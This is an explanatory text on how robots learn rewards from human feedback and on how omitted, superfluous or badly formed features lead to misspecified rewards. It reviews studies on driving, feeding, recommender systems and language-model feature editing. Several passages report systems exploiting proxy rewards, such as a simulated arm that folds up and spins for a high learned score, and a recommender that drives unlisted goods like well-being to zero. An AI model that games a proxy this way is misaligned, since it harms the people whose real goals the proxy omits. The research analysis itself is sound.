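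They illustrate this with a simulated person called Alice, who gives values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to a ball, a square and a triangle on a three-lane road. The algorithm has to estimate how strongly Alice prefers always steering right to always steering left. The correct answer is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the feasible set allowed anything from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback had not established which of the two Alice preferred. The robust answer is the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82 and was wrong by 0.19. An arbitrary choice from the feasible set could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. This is one small demonstration, in which the algorithm had exact knowledge of the policies and the road.

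Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to the method, because the feasible set depends on a rule for interpreting feedback. One rule that Lazzati and Metelli use is that a demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance by at most a certain amount, which someone has to specify. Without any such rule, the feasible set would contain every reward function, and the smallest worst-case loss would be at least half of the largest possible loss.

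Suppose the coffee robot's designer has fixed the weight on length at −1 and allows the weight on exposure to be anything from 0 to −10. The person has chosen route B, which is 0.5 longer than route A, so avoiding exposure must be worth at least 0.5 to them. In another room, going round the laptop adds 3 to the route's length. If the robot goes round, it loses at most 2.5, which happens if avoiding exposure is worth only 0.5. If it goes straight over, it could lose as much as 7, so the cautious choice is to go round. But if the designer had set the limit for the exposure weight at −4, going over could lose at most 1, and with the same rule and the same feedback the robot would go over the laptop.

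## Writing the feature set, and what an omitted feature costs

In the last example, the designer was unsure how much exposure mattered but had included it as a feature. If a designer leaves exposure out, the robot cannot learn a weight for it from any amount of feedback and has to explain the person's behaviour with the remaining features.

### What a designer writes, and what it buys

A hand-written feature is a formula that turns a motion into a number. In 2020, Bobu and colleagues wrote three for a robot arm that moves cups from a shelf to a table. The first, efficiency, adds up the squared speeds along the motion. The second adds up the cup's distance from the table at every moment. The third adds up max(0, L − d), where d is the distance to a laptop and L is the radius of a zone around it, so the sum is zero if the cup stays outside the zone. These formulas contain decisions that the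 user never sees. Someone had to choose L, and because the zone is spherical, a cup held above the laptop gets the same value as one held the same distance to its side, even though coffee spilled from above would land on the laptop.

In return, the robot had to learn only three weights, and the researchers limited it to 19 combinations of them. Twelve people each guided the arm once to carry a cup of coffee past the laptop without endangering it. For 10 of them, that one demonstration was enough for the robot to identify the right combination with high confidence.

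A short list of named features also lets people check a reward by reading it. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed hand-written rewards from 19 papers on cars that learn to drive by trial and error. They could calculate how nine of these rewards would score two imaginary trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway and one in which it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the trip with the crash a higher score.

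The same arithmetic shows how often a car can crash before staying parked earns more than driving. Suppose a completed trip earns 1, staying parked earns 0, and a crash halfway earns 0.5 for progress minus a penalty c. Driving then beats staying parked whenever the car completes more than c − 0.5 trips per crash. A designer who wants at least a million safe trips per crash needs a penalty of about a million, which few people would guess. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving would beat staying parked for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimated for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. This fault can be found without training a car. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, however. A heavy penalty can also teach a car that still crashes often to stay parked.

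Even a short feature list can take a lot of work to write. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had written a weighted sum, trained a car on it, and adjusted the weights or features until they liked the driving. A list tuned this way may suit only the learning algorithm and roads used in the tuning. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found similar weaknesses in later driving research, including formulas that combine conflicting goals crudely, ignore context, or fit only one use case.

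### A kitchen with one feature missing

Suppose the coffee robot's designer lists only route length. In the kitchen with the laptop, the robot sees ten demonstrations. Eight take route B, of length 1.5, and two take route A, of length 1.0. This is close to the 82% expected from the coffee drinker's true weights of −1 on length and −2 on exposure. The robot has only θ, the weight on length, to explain these choices with. With β = 1:

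P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5θ)) = 0.8

θ = ln 4 / 0.5 ≈ +2.8

The robot concludes that the person likes long routes. In a kitchen without a laptop, it scores a route of length 1 at 2.8 and a route of length 3 at 8.3, so it takes the longer one, although the true rewards are −1 and −3 respectively.

The quality of the fit doesn't reveal the mistake. The robot's model predicts exactly the 80% it observed, so it fits the ten demonstrations slightly better than the true reward does. If the person gave a thousand demonstrations in the same kitchen and took route B in 800 of them, the robot would arrive at the same weight with more certainty. The designer could catch the mistake by watching the robot in a different kitchen, or by noticing that the weight's sign makes no sense. Forbidding positive weights would help only a little, because the best fit would then be zero and the robot would be indifferent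 between the two routes.

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, worked out how much such an omission can cost. They scale the true weights so that their squares add up to 1, and consider a learner that sees only some of the features. The "teaching risk" ρ measures how much of the true reward lies in directions the learner cannot see. When the learner simply lacks some of the features, ρ is the square root of the sum of the squared missing weights. If the learner matches the demonstrator perfectly on the features it does see, its true performance can still differ from the demonstrator's by up to

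ρ × (the largest distance between the feature totals of any two policies)

For the coffee drinker, leaving out exposure gives ρ = 2/√5, or about 0.89 out of a possible 1. If the weight on exposure were −0.1 instead of −2, ρ would be about 0.1. Without the exposure feature, the robot cannot distinguish a route of length 1.5 that goes around the laptop from one of the same length that passes over it, so imitating the length perfectly doesn't protect the laptop.

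Better demonstrations may not help either. Haug and colleagues describe a row of five cells whose rewards rise from left to right, and a learner that can recognise only the middle cell. A teacher who demonstrates the best policy heads for the right-hand end. To the learner, this looks the same as heading for the left-hand end, the worst cell. The teacher can guarantee a better result by demonstrating a mediocre policy that stays near the middle. In larger simulated grids, learners often did well even when ρ was fairly high, so the bound is pessimistic. Calculating ρ also requires the true weights, including those of the missing features, so a designer who has overlooked a feature cannot use ρ to discover the oversight.

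In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot to bring food on a spoon to a person's mouth, using a reward learned from comparisons. The robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model's inputs included everything relevant. When they left out information about the food, success fell to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it. A robot with the same restricted inputs succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to perform the task.

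### What happens to whatever nobody mentioned

The one-feature robot failed because it learned a weight with the wrong sign. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a designer who gets the direction of every listed feature right but leaves something out. The paper describes the world by L attributes, and the person is better off with more of any of them. The attributes draw on shared resources, so they cannot all be high at once, and each has a minimum value. The designer writes a proxy reward that increases with some of the attributes, but not all, and the robot maximizes this proxy.

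Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on one the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy's value, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but puts only the first two in the proxy. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. To put numbers on it, suppose the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and that no attribute can fall below zero:

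| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True utility improves in the first half of the process, so a designer who stopped checking at the midpoint would think the proxy was working. In the second half, the proxy keeps rising while true utility falls below its starting value.

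The damage here is limited, because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. A second theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives two conditions under which the damage has no limit. The first is that moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Formally, for every level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good is compact, which here amounts to being bounded. The second is that some unmentioned attribute has a low enough minimum value. Together, these conditions guarantee that optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy will eventually push true utility below any given level.

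Diminishing returns are the usual reason the first condition holds, since each additional unit of resources put into revenue adds less utility than the last. Without diminishing returns, omitting an attribute can be harmless. For example, if two attributes trade one for one and utility is their sum, a robot can move resources from one to the other indefinitely without making the person worse off.

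Real settings often break these assumptions. Attributes do not always compete for resources, since a robot that moves more slowly to save its motors may also spill less coffee. If the laptop stands away from the shortest route, leaving out exposure does no harm. It also matters how far an attribute can fall. A spill can ruin a laptop only once, while a community's well-being can probably fall a long way. The theorem also assumes that the robot optimises without limit, and the midway row of the table shows what can be gained by stopping early. However, the model can also understate the danger, because it assumes that the proxy points the right way on the features it includes, which is not true of the robot with a weight of +2.8 on length. The theorem is good evidence that omissions are dangerous under strong optimisation when goals compete, but it doesn't establish that every omission is ruinous.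 Unlike the information bound on safe rewards in the previous section, it doesn't indicate how long a sufficient list of features would be.

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is to make the robot keep every unmentioned attribute at its current level. If the proxy values the listed attributes as the person does, any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility. But the robot would have to hold steady many things that nobody has named, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard to build.

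The other remedy is to let the person change the proxy at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing if the robot may waste resources, because it could ruin an unmentioned attribute for a negligible gain, and the person's safest choice would be to switch it off immediately. If the robot gives up unmentioned attributes only to improve listed ones, the person can do better. At each step, they should list the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the utility gained per unit of resources. In the recommendation example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its value. At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and quality and about 0.07 for the other two, so the designer's original proxy is the right one to begin with. At the midpoint all four sensitivities are equal and utility is at its maximum, so the person should stop the system there. More generally, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell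 show that combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, provided that returns diminish smoothly.

This shortens the list of attributes the person has to give the robot at any one time. But to choose that list, they must know which attributes currently matter most, including those not on it, and they must react before the robot has changed the world very much. Most of the specification work moves from the designer to whoever supervises the robot.

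### Detecting that a feature is missing

A supervisor can add a missing feature only after noticing that it is missing, and the robot may be able to help them notice. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) proposed that the robot estimate β, which designers usually fix in advance. The estimate is high if some combination of weights makes the person's behaviour look nearly optimal. If the behaviour looks random under every combination, the estimate is low, and the person may be pursuing something that is not on the feature list. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every weight, so the robot can compare values of β only if it keeps the overall size of the weights fixed, as the 2020 version of the method does for demonstrations.

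When someone pushes the robot's arm, the robot compares the push, u, with the gentlest push, u*, that would have changed its features by the same amount:

β = k / (2 × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, which is seven for an arm with seven joints. Suppose the robot's only feature is distance from the table. A person who wants the cup lower pushes almost straight down, with a squared effort of 10 when 9 would have been enough, so β is 3.5. Another person twists the cup upright and happens to lower it as well. The squared effort is again 10, but a squared effort of 2 would have lowered the cup as much, so β is about 0.44. The less likely a correction is to concern a listed feature, the less the robot learns from it. To turn β into that probability, the researchers first had to collect corrections from 12 people whose intentions they knew. This calibration adds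 specification work, since it had to be done separately for each feature.

In a user study with 12 participants, people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. The robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one with a fixed β when the relevant feature was missing, but not when it was present. Participants noticed less unwanted learning, but they did not rate the robot significantly higher on completing the task or understanding what they wanted. That makes sense, because a robot that ignores a correction it can't explain avoids unwanted learning but still carries the cup at the wrong angle.

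The 2020 paper extended the method to demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to keep the coffee away from their own bodies, a goal that none of the robot's three features could represent. The robot correctly found that no combination of weights explained the demonstrations, and it assigned low confidence to every combination.

With a different starting position, however, some demonstrations that avoided the person's body also stayed far from the laptop. From one of these, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop. The one-feature coffee robot would make the same kind of mistake if it could consider both liking and disliking long routes. A liking for long routes explains the ten demonstrations very well, with a β of 2.8, so the robot has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. If the designer has ruled out that liking, the best value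 of β is 0, which explains the demonstrations about six times better than a β of 1. The robot can then tell that something is missing, but only because the designer had already built in an assumption about people.

Confidence can also be low when no feature is missing, because people are clumsy or because the robot's model of a good demonstration is wrong. In another test, Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, a feature the robot already had. Since that feature adds up the cup's distance from the table at every moment, the ideal motion drops straight to the table and stays just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which looked more natural but which the robot treated as noise. A single demonstration could leave the robot's confidence low, though all 12 together led it to the right answer. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish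 a missing feature from a faulty model of how people choose.

A feature may also be on the list but badly learned, perhaps because the robot had too few examples. Bobu and Peng point out that the robot should then ask for more data about that feature rather than for a new feature. They leave open how the robot could tell which feature needs repair.

More varied demonstrations help with all these confusions, because a wrong explanation is less likely to fit them all, but they take more of the user's time. This kind of detection also gets weaker as the designer adds features, because some combination of them is more likely to fit by accident. Even when it works, the robot learns only that something is missing, and a person or a language model still has to supply the feature.

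### When the list is too long

A designer who worries about omissions might include every feature that could matter. Suppose the coffee robot's list has length, exposure and the number of bends in the route. Route A is straight, and route B has two bends. With the weight on length fixed at −1 for simplicity, B is better by 1.5 if the weights are −2 on exposure and 0 on bends, and also if they are 0 on exposure and +1 on bends. However many times the person chooses between these two routes, the robot can't learn whether they are protecting a laptop or like bends.

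Many learning algorithms break such ties by choosing small weights. Here, the combination with the smallest sum of squares is −0.4 on exposure and +0.8 on bends. Bends get the larger weight because the two routes differ by two bends but only one unit of exposure. In a kitchen without a laptop, the robot would score a straight route of length 1 at −1 and a route of length 1.5 with two bends at +0.1, so it would take the route with bends.

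Tien and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target. The true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the reward model also received the arm's joint angles and speeds. It learned from 52,326 comparisons that a program generated from the true reward. On new comparisons of the same kind, it picked the better motion 96.6% of the time. Yet the arm trained on this reward learned to fold up and spin, and it reached the target in only 10% of attempts, against 83% for an arm trained on the true reward.

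Fast motions had been slightly more common among the good examples, so the reward model gave a small positive weight to speed. The arm spun much faster than anything in the training data, so even that small weight produced a very high score. Its behaviour scored 45 under the learned reward, compared with about 3 for the arm trained on the true reward. Performance got worse almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant features, and removing them all improved it greatly.

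Held-out comparisons may not reveal this failure, because they come from the same range of motions as the training data. It shows up only when someone watches what the robot does as it optimises the reward. When Tien and colleagues added random errors to the simulated person's choices, performance dropped sharply while accuracy on held-out comparisons stayed high.

Duplicated features cause a milder problem. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driving reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs. A crash that damages the car is then penalised twice, and the designer may find it hard to see its total weight in the reward.

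Removing irrelevant features is not always enough, because the designer can supply a relevant feature in a form that lets the reward model learn the wrong preference. In the feeding task, the spoon's position relative to the mouth was relevant, but the designer supplied it as a signed difference when what mattered was the distance. Most of the training motions approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to favour a smaller signed difference. Because that difference becomes negative beyond the mouth, the robot scored best by moving the spoon past the person's head.

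In another task, the robot had to scratch an itch on a person's arm. A motion counted as a scratch only if it touched the right place, moved far enough from the previous point of contact, and did not press too hard. The reward model's inputs contained all the information needed to identify a scratch, but the robot failed. It still failed when the researchers tried increasing the data to tens of thousands of comparisons, using a larger network, making the comparisons error-free and removing the irrelevant features. Its performance improved dramatically when they added a single hand-written feature that recorded whether a scratch had taken place.

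## Getting features from users and language models

The scratching robot improved because a researcher saw what was missing and knew how to write it as a formula. Researchers have tried to get features from users and language models, so that the designer has fewer to write. A robot's owner often knows what matters in their own kitchen but can't write the formula, while a language model can write formulas quickly but has no information about that kitchen.

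### Teaching a feature by moving the robot

People are unreliable at rating how exposed the laptop is for a given position of the mug, and a robot would need a great many of these ratings. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) ask the robot's owner for a movement instead, which they call a feature trace. The owner holds the mug over the laptop, where exposure is highest, and guides it away until the distance feels safe, so exposure should fall along the way. The owner then repeats the movement in other directions and from other heights.

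The robot learns only that each position in a trace is less exposed than the ones before it, not how exposed any single position is. A trace of 31 positions gives 465 pairs of positions to compare. A small neural network assigns each position a value, and the Bradley–Terry model uses these values in place of rewards to compute P(s > s′), the probability that position s has more of the feature than position s′.

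In a longer account from 2022, Bobu and colleagues train the network to minimise L = L_order + λ·L_ends, where:

L_order = −Σ log P(s > s′), over all pairs in which s comes before s′ in the same trace

L_ends = −Σ [log P(s > s′) + log P(s′ > s)], over pairs of first positions, and pairs of last positions, from different traces

If the network gives 0.8 to an earlier position and 0.3 to a later one, that pair adds 0.47 to L_order. If the values were swapped, it would add 0.97. L_ends is smallest when all traces share the same starting value and the same final value. Without L_ends, the network could order every trace correctly and still treat the left side of the laptop as more dangerous than the right. Ten traces of this length give 4,650 ordered pairs and 90 pairs of ends.

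The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then sets the weight using the earlier correction that it couldn't explain. It needs that correction because a trace shows what exposure is, but not how much the owner minds it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) therefore classifies feature traces as a purely supplementary form of feedback.

Bobu and colleagues first taught six features to a real robot arm themselves. Four traces were enough for distance from the table or from a laptop, but a feature that discouraged passing between two objects needed more. They then compared the method with a network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations, in three tasks, each with one feature missing. The demonstrations were longer than the traces, so the network had more data, but the reward built on taught features was still closer to the true reward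 at every amount of data. Extra demonstrations did not steadily improve the network's reward. One likely reason is that good demonstrations avoid the space above the laptop, while traces start there.

Next, 12 people each taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, giving ten traces per feature. The resulting features were much better than those from an untrained network and not significantly worse than the researchers' own. Rewards built on them also beat rewards that a network had learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. However, all 12 people had technical backgrounds, the researchers told them which features to teach, and experts supplied the corrections that set the weights. The study therefore doesn't show whether an owner who dislikes a robot's route could work out which feature is missing. Abstract features such as comfort would also be hard to teach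 by tracing.

Noisy teaching can cancel a taught feature's advantage over raw observations, as it did in the comparison mentioned earlier. Suppose the taught exposure feature is 0.7 for route A and 0.5 for route B, when the correct values are 1 and 0. To match the coffee drinker's preference for B by 1.5, the robot needs a weight of −10 on exposure, five times the true weight. An error of 0.1 in the feature anywhere else then counts as much as one unit of route length.

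### Editing the list in plain language

Saying "laptop" is quicker than tracing ten paths away from one. ALGAE, which Peng and colleagues published in 2024, uses a language model to propose a new feature from the person's spoken or written correction and their demonstrations. It can only add features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* presents a method called FLEX that can also broaden and remove them. Suppose the coffee robot's list contains the distance to a bowl, and the owner protests about coffee on the laptop. FLEX then makes three edits:

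1. **Add.** A language model judges whether the current list covers the complaint. Since it doesn't, the model names a new feature, distance to the laptop, and writes the code that computes it.
2. **Generalise.** The model infers the purpose behind the complaint, which is to protect electronics from liquid, and rewrites the feature as distance to electronic devices.
3. **Mask.** The model considers each feature in turn and removes any that the task doesn't need, such as distance to the bowl.

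The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. With ALGAE, it would keep the bowl on its list and would not protect a phone.

The researchers compared FLEX with three alternatives in a simulated grid world, using simulated demonstrations and corrections they wrote themselves. A score of 1 means the best possible path and 0 means the worst.

| Method | Only adding needed | Only generalising needed | Only masking needed | All three needed |
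|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| List everything, then mask | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| One request for a new list | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The language model, GPT-4o, made more mistakes than these scores suggest. When each operation was tested separately 105 times, the model made the wrong edit in 8.6% of trials for adding, 5.7% for generalising and 3.8% for masking. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would result in at least one wrong edit. Learning from the demonstrations probably offsets some of these errors, since an unnecessary feature can end up with a weight near zero.

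In a user study, 12 people typed corrections for simulated robots that carried coffee, a candle or a bowling ball. They rated FLEX significantly above ALGAE for doing the task, understanding what they meant and leaving other behaviour alone. They rated it significantly above the method that lists everything and then masks only for understanding. FLEX's ratings for ease of use did not differ significantly from those of either method, so the study is weak evidence that FLEX saves the owner effort. The researchers also chose the preferences in advance. When they later combined the participants' sentences with expert demonstrations on a real arm, FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of each sequence of corrections.

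FLEX uses language only to decide which features matter. If the owner asks the robot to stay even further from the laptop, FLEX ignores how much further, so the owner has to show the robot.

### Letting language models propose the whole list

FLEX relies on complaints to reveal missing features, which is a poor approach for a pandemic policy. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) have language models propose the features before the system has acted. In the first stage of their method, EARS, one model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator. They discuss what people might want, drop whatever the system can't measure, and write each remaining objective as a short program. They also guess the lowest and highest total that each feature could reach.

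In the second stage, EARS learns the weights from comparisons between imagined trajectories, each of which is only a set of feature totals drawn at random from the guessed ranges. For example, EARS could ask the coffee drinker to choose between a route of length 1.0 with exposure 1 and a route of length 1.5 with exposure 0, without anyone having to move a robot. It generates many pairs that differ in at most two features and asks about the pair on which the rewards that still seem plausible differ most.

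Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on simulated lockdown rules, insulin doses and highway traffic, with two true rewards for each. They scored each learned reward by how closely its ranking of 500 trajectories matched the true reward's ranking, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

In the baseline, Gemini 3 wrote the reward itself. One prompt contained only the task and the available measurements. Another added a very detailed description, which a language model had written after reading the code of the true reward. This description included exchange rates, for instance that a rise of one percentage point in critical cases is as bad as the strictest lockdown. On one of the insulin rewards, Gemini scored 0.21 with the description and 0.16 without it, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. In each of the three domains, Gemini failed to produce one of the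 rewards even with the detailed description.

The detailed description did work for some of the other rewards. It raised the score from at most 0.20 to 0.84 on the second insulin reward, and from 0.67 to 1.00 on the second traffic reward. That traffic reward was the average speed of all vehicles, while the insulin reward that Gemini got wrong involved a logarithm, a power and a square. Overall, a detailed description often failed to help, mainly with complicated rewards, though a stronger model might make better use of it.

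EARS can instead have a language model read the same kind of description and answer the comparisons. With a less detailed description, like one a careful person might write, EARS scored 0.85 on the complicated insulin reward, while Gemini scored 0.27 when it wrote the reward directly. A model may be able to judge which of two outcomes better fits a description even if it can't turn the description into a good formula. EARS usually did better than direct prompting in these tests, but it did worse on one of the traffic rewards.

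The proposed features seem to be essential. In a test with 2,000 simulated comparisons, EARS scored 0.74 and 0.71 on the two insulin rewards. When the comparisons used raw measurements instead of the proposed features, the scores fell to 0.44 and 0.07. These figures may be somewhat inflated, because the simulated answers came from a stand-in for the true reward that the researchers had fitted to the same trajectories they used for scoring. The tests in which a language model answered did not have this problem.

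No person answered any of the comparisons in these experiments. At five seconds each, 2,000 answers would take someone nearly three hours. Some questions would also be strange because EARS draws the totals independently. For example, a question could describe a lockdown that stays at its strictest level throughout and also changes constantly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can judge such cases.

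### Using language to rule features out

The robot in the previous section that couldn't tell whether its owner was protecting a laptop or liked bends needed to know what to ignore. An instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" would have been enough. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, describe each scene with 19 numbers, such as the positions of the gripper, the laptop and a person. A language model reads the instruction and marks each number as relevant or irrelevant. The robot then learns from demonstrations by minimising:

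J = L_demo + λ·L_mask

L_demo measures how poorly the reward explains the demonstrations. To compute L_mask, the training program changes each irrelevant number at random and adds up how much the reward changes. Any nonzero weight on bends would increase this penalty. The robot would therefore choose −2 for exposure and 0 for bends from the weights that explain the coffee drinker's choices equally well.

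Hwang and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of deleting the numbers marked irrelevant, but it did badly when the marks came from a language model. One wrong mark could delete something the robot needs. With the penalty, the robot needed on average 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than with an existing method that treats the instruction as just another input. Both the preferences and the demonstrations in this test were simulated.

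When instructions were clear, the language model marked every relevant number as relevant, but about a fifth of the numbers it marked were irrelevant. With vague instructions such as "Stay away", almost half of the marked numbers were irrelevant. For these cases, the researchers showed a language model the demonstration alongside the shortest route and asked it to explain the difference. It recovered the intended instruction 76% of the time. The share of marked numbers that were irrelevant then fell to about 30%, but the share of relevant numbers it missed rose slightly, from 9% to 12%.

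Two experts also gave 1,200 demonstrations on a real arm, following preferences that the researchers had set. Measured by the true reward, the robot's routes with Masked IRL fell short of the best available route by 45% less than its routes with the older method. Masked IRL reduces effort in the strict sense, because people give fewer demonstrations for a result at least as good, though they must add a sentence to each demonstration. It is not yet known whether untrained people would benefit as much.

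### Asking about what the person neglected

A person who concentrates on keeping a mug upright may pass the laptop at a different distance every time. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, treat this variation as a clue. They extend the noisily rational model by giving each feature its own β for how carefully the person attended to it. A demonstration depends on β × θ for each feature. If this product is near zero for the laptop, the distance to it will vary widely, but the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop (θ is zero) or wasn't paying attention to it (β is zero).

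To find out how much variation is normal, the researchers simulate demonstrators who attend to each possible combination of features. The robot compares the real demonstrations with the simulated ones, tells the owner which feature it is uncertain about, and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from these additional demonstrations, it gives the most weight to the feature it asked about.

Merker and colleagues tested the request with 12 people and a real robot arm. All participants knew the four goals, and the robot always named the right feature, so the study did not test whether it could find that feature by itself. On a scale from 0 to 1, the learned reward improved by 0.021 after an explanation. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned. These small differences came largely from the robot's information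 about which feature the person had attended to, and they were no longer significant when all three conditions used the same weighting. People did not find the explained requests less work, and five preferred them, as many as preferred to see the robot's own attempt.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The robot keeps what it learned about the features the person taught well, discards what it seemed to learn about the neglected features, and sets the weights of irrelevant ones close to zero. It is then very uncertain only about the neglected features, so the most informative questions are about them. The largest gain over the standard method in any single case was 30.8%, after four questions. Averaged over 20 simulated configurations, the gain was 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten.

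The 12 people in this user study answered questions about simulated motions, and the researchers again told the robot which features had been neglected. The participants reported much lower physical demand than a separate group who had guided a real robot arm (3.8 against 31.7 on a standard workload questionnaire). Their overall workload was also lower (17.4 against 24.2), but that difference was not significant. The method clearly reduces physical effort but may not reduce mental effort much.

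Asking people to focus on one feature also has drawbacks. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise that feature over the others, and another liked balancing them all. In simulations with one neglected feature, the learned reward improved over the first few explained questions and then declined, because the answers contained no information about how to weigh that feature against the rest.

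### What people still have to specify

All of these methods depend on measurements that a designer selected. The feature traces used the positions of the robot's joints and nearby objects, and the orientation of its gripper. Spurious correlations made it hard to train on positions and orientations together, so Bobu and colleagues gave the network one or the other. A designer who does the same has to know in advance what kind of feature the owner will teach. In EARS, the language models discard any objective that the available measurements can't express, so the final reward omits it, with the risks that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell described.

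Both of Merker and colleagues' methods also need a list of candidate features. FLEX can extend its list, but the language model could generalise only to properties that the researchers had written by hand for each object. The laptop's properties were "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic". Without "electronic", the laptop and the phone would have shared only "metal". The prompt also included a sample distance feature with a fixed-size zone around the object, much like the radius that designers used to choose by hand.

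The language model also has to predict what people care about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues have it judge whether "a typical human would consider" each feature necessary, and the prompt tells it to answer no when this is unclear. The apple, bowl, fork and marker in their simulated scene were irrelevant by design, so the typical answer was also the right one. If an owner had left bread dough to rise in the bowl, the bowl would matter, but the robot would already have dropped it from the list of features. The FLEX paper acknowledges that its method handles widely shared preferences easily but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones.

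The wording of even an ordinary preference can be ambiguous. In two of FLEX's kitchen scenarios, the robot starts with the same features and receives the same correction, "Don't burn yourself on the stove." The researchers expected the robot to avoid all sources of heat in one scenario and only the stove in the other.

Finally, someone has to notice when the list of features is wrong. Participants in the FLEX study could compare the robot's route with an ideal route on the screen, but an owner at home would not have an ideal route to look at. Errors can also easily stay hidden. In one test sequence, a phone lies so close to the laptop that a robot with only a laptop feature avoids both, and the owner has no reason to complain. The error shows only after someone removes the laptop and the robot carries the coffee over the phone.

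## Choosing proxy tasks for learning a representation

The designer of a robot with a camera can train a neural network on a proxy task and build the reward on the representation it learns, rather than starting from named features. The designer trains the network on unlabelled observations, such as hours of kitchen video, using a problem whose answer is already in the data, such as reconstructing each image from a compressed version. The designer then discards the part of the network that produces the answer and keeps the earlier part, which turns an image into an embedding of perhaps 32 numbers. From a person's comparisons or demonstrations, the robot learns a small reward function that takes the embedding as input.

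Researchers call such tasks self-supervised because the answers come from the data. Next-word prediction, which developers use to pretrain language models, is one example. A reward over an embedding of 32 numbers should take far fewer comparisons to learn than one over thousands of pixels. But if the embedding has lost something the person cares about, more comparisons can't recover it.

### What four common tasks keep and discard

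According to the survey by Bobu and colleagues, designers choose reconstruction to shed irrelevant detail, forward dynamics to capture what constrains movement, and inverse dynamics to recover the robot's actions. What a network actually retains depends on what helps it get the answer right:

| Proxy task | What the network must produce | Tends to keep | Tends to discard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | The original image, from a compressed version | Large or high-contrast areas | Small or faint details |
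| Forward dynamics | The next observation, from the current one and the robot's action | Things that move or obstruct movement | Things that neither move nor get in the way, if the network predicts only a summary of the next image |
| Inverse dynamics | The action, from two successive observations | The robot's own position and whatever it pushes | Anything the action doesn't change |
| Contrastive learning | Similar embeddings for altered copies of one image, different ones for other images | Whatever survives the alterations | Whatever the alterations change |

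Inverse dynamics would be a poor proxy task for the coffee robot. If the gripper is two centimetres further left in the second image, the network can infer the action from the gripper alone and ignore the laptop. Contrastive learning can also discard useful information, depending on how the designer alters the images. Random recolouring teaches the network to ignore colour, which may be the only visible difference between a full mug and an empty one.

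### A spill of ten pixels

Suppose the robot's camera takes images of 100 by 100 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and the designer chooses reconstruction as the proxy task. The error is the sum of the squared differences between the original and the redrawn image, so it can be at most 10,000. If a coffee spill on the table covers 10 pixels, a network that redraws everything except the spill perfectly has an error of at most 10, or 0.1% of the maximum. If one training image in a hundred contains such a spill, ignoring spills adds at most 0.001% of the maximum to the average error.

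Now suppose a shadow falls across 1,000 pixels and darkens each by 0.2. Leaving out the shadow adds 1,000 × 0.2² = 40 to the error, at least four times as much as leaving out the spill. If the embedding has room for only one of them, keeping the shadow gives the lower error, even though the spill may be all the person cares about. A clean table and a wet one then get the same embedding and therefore the same reward.

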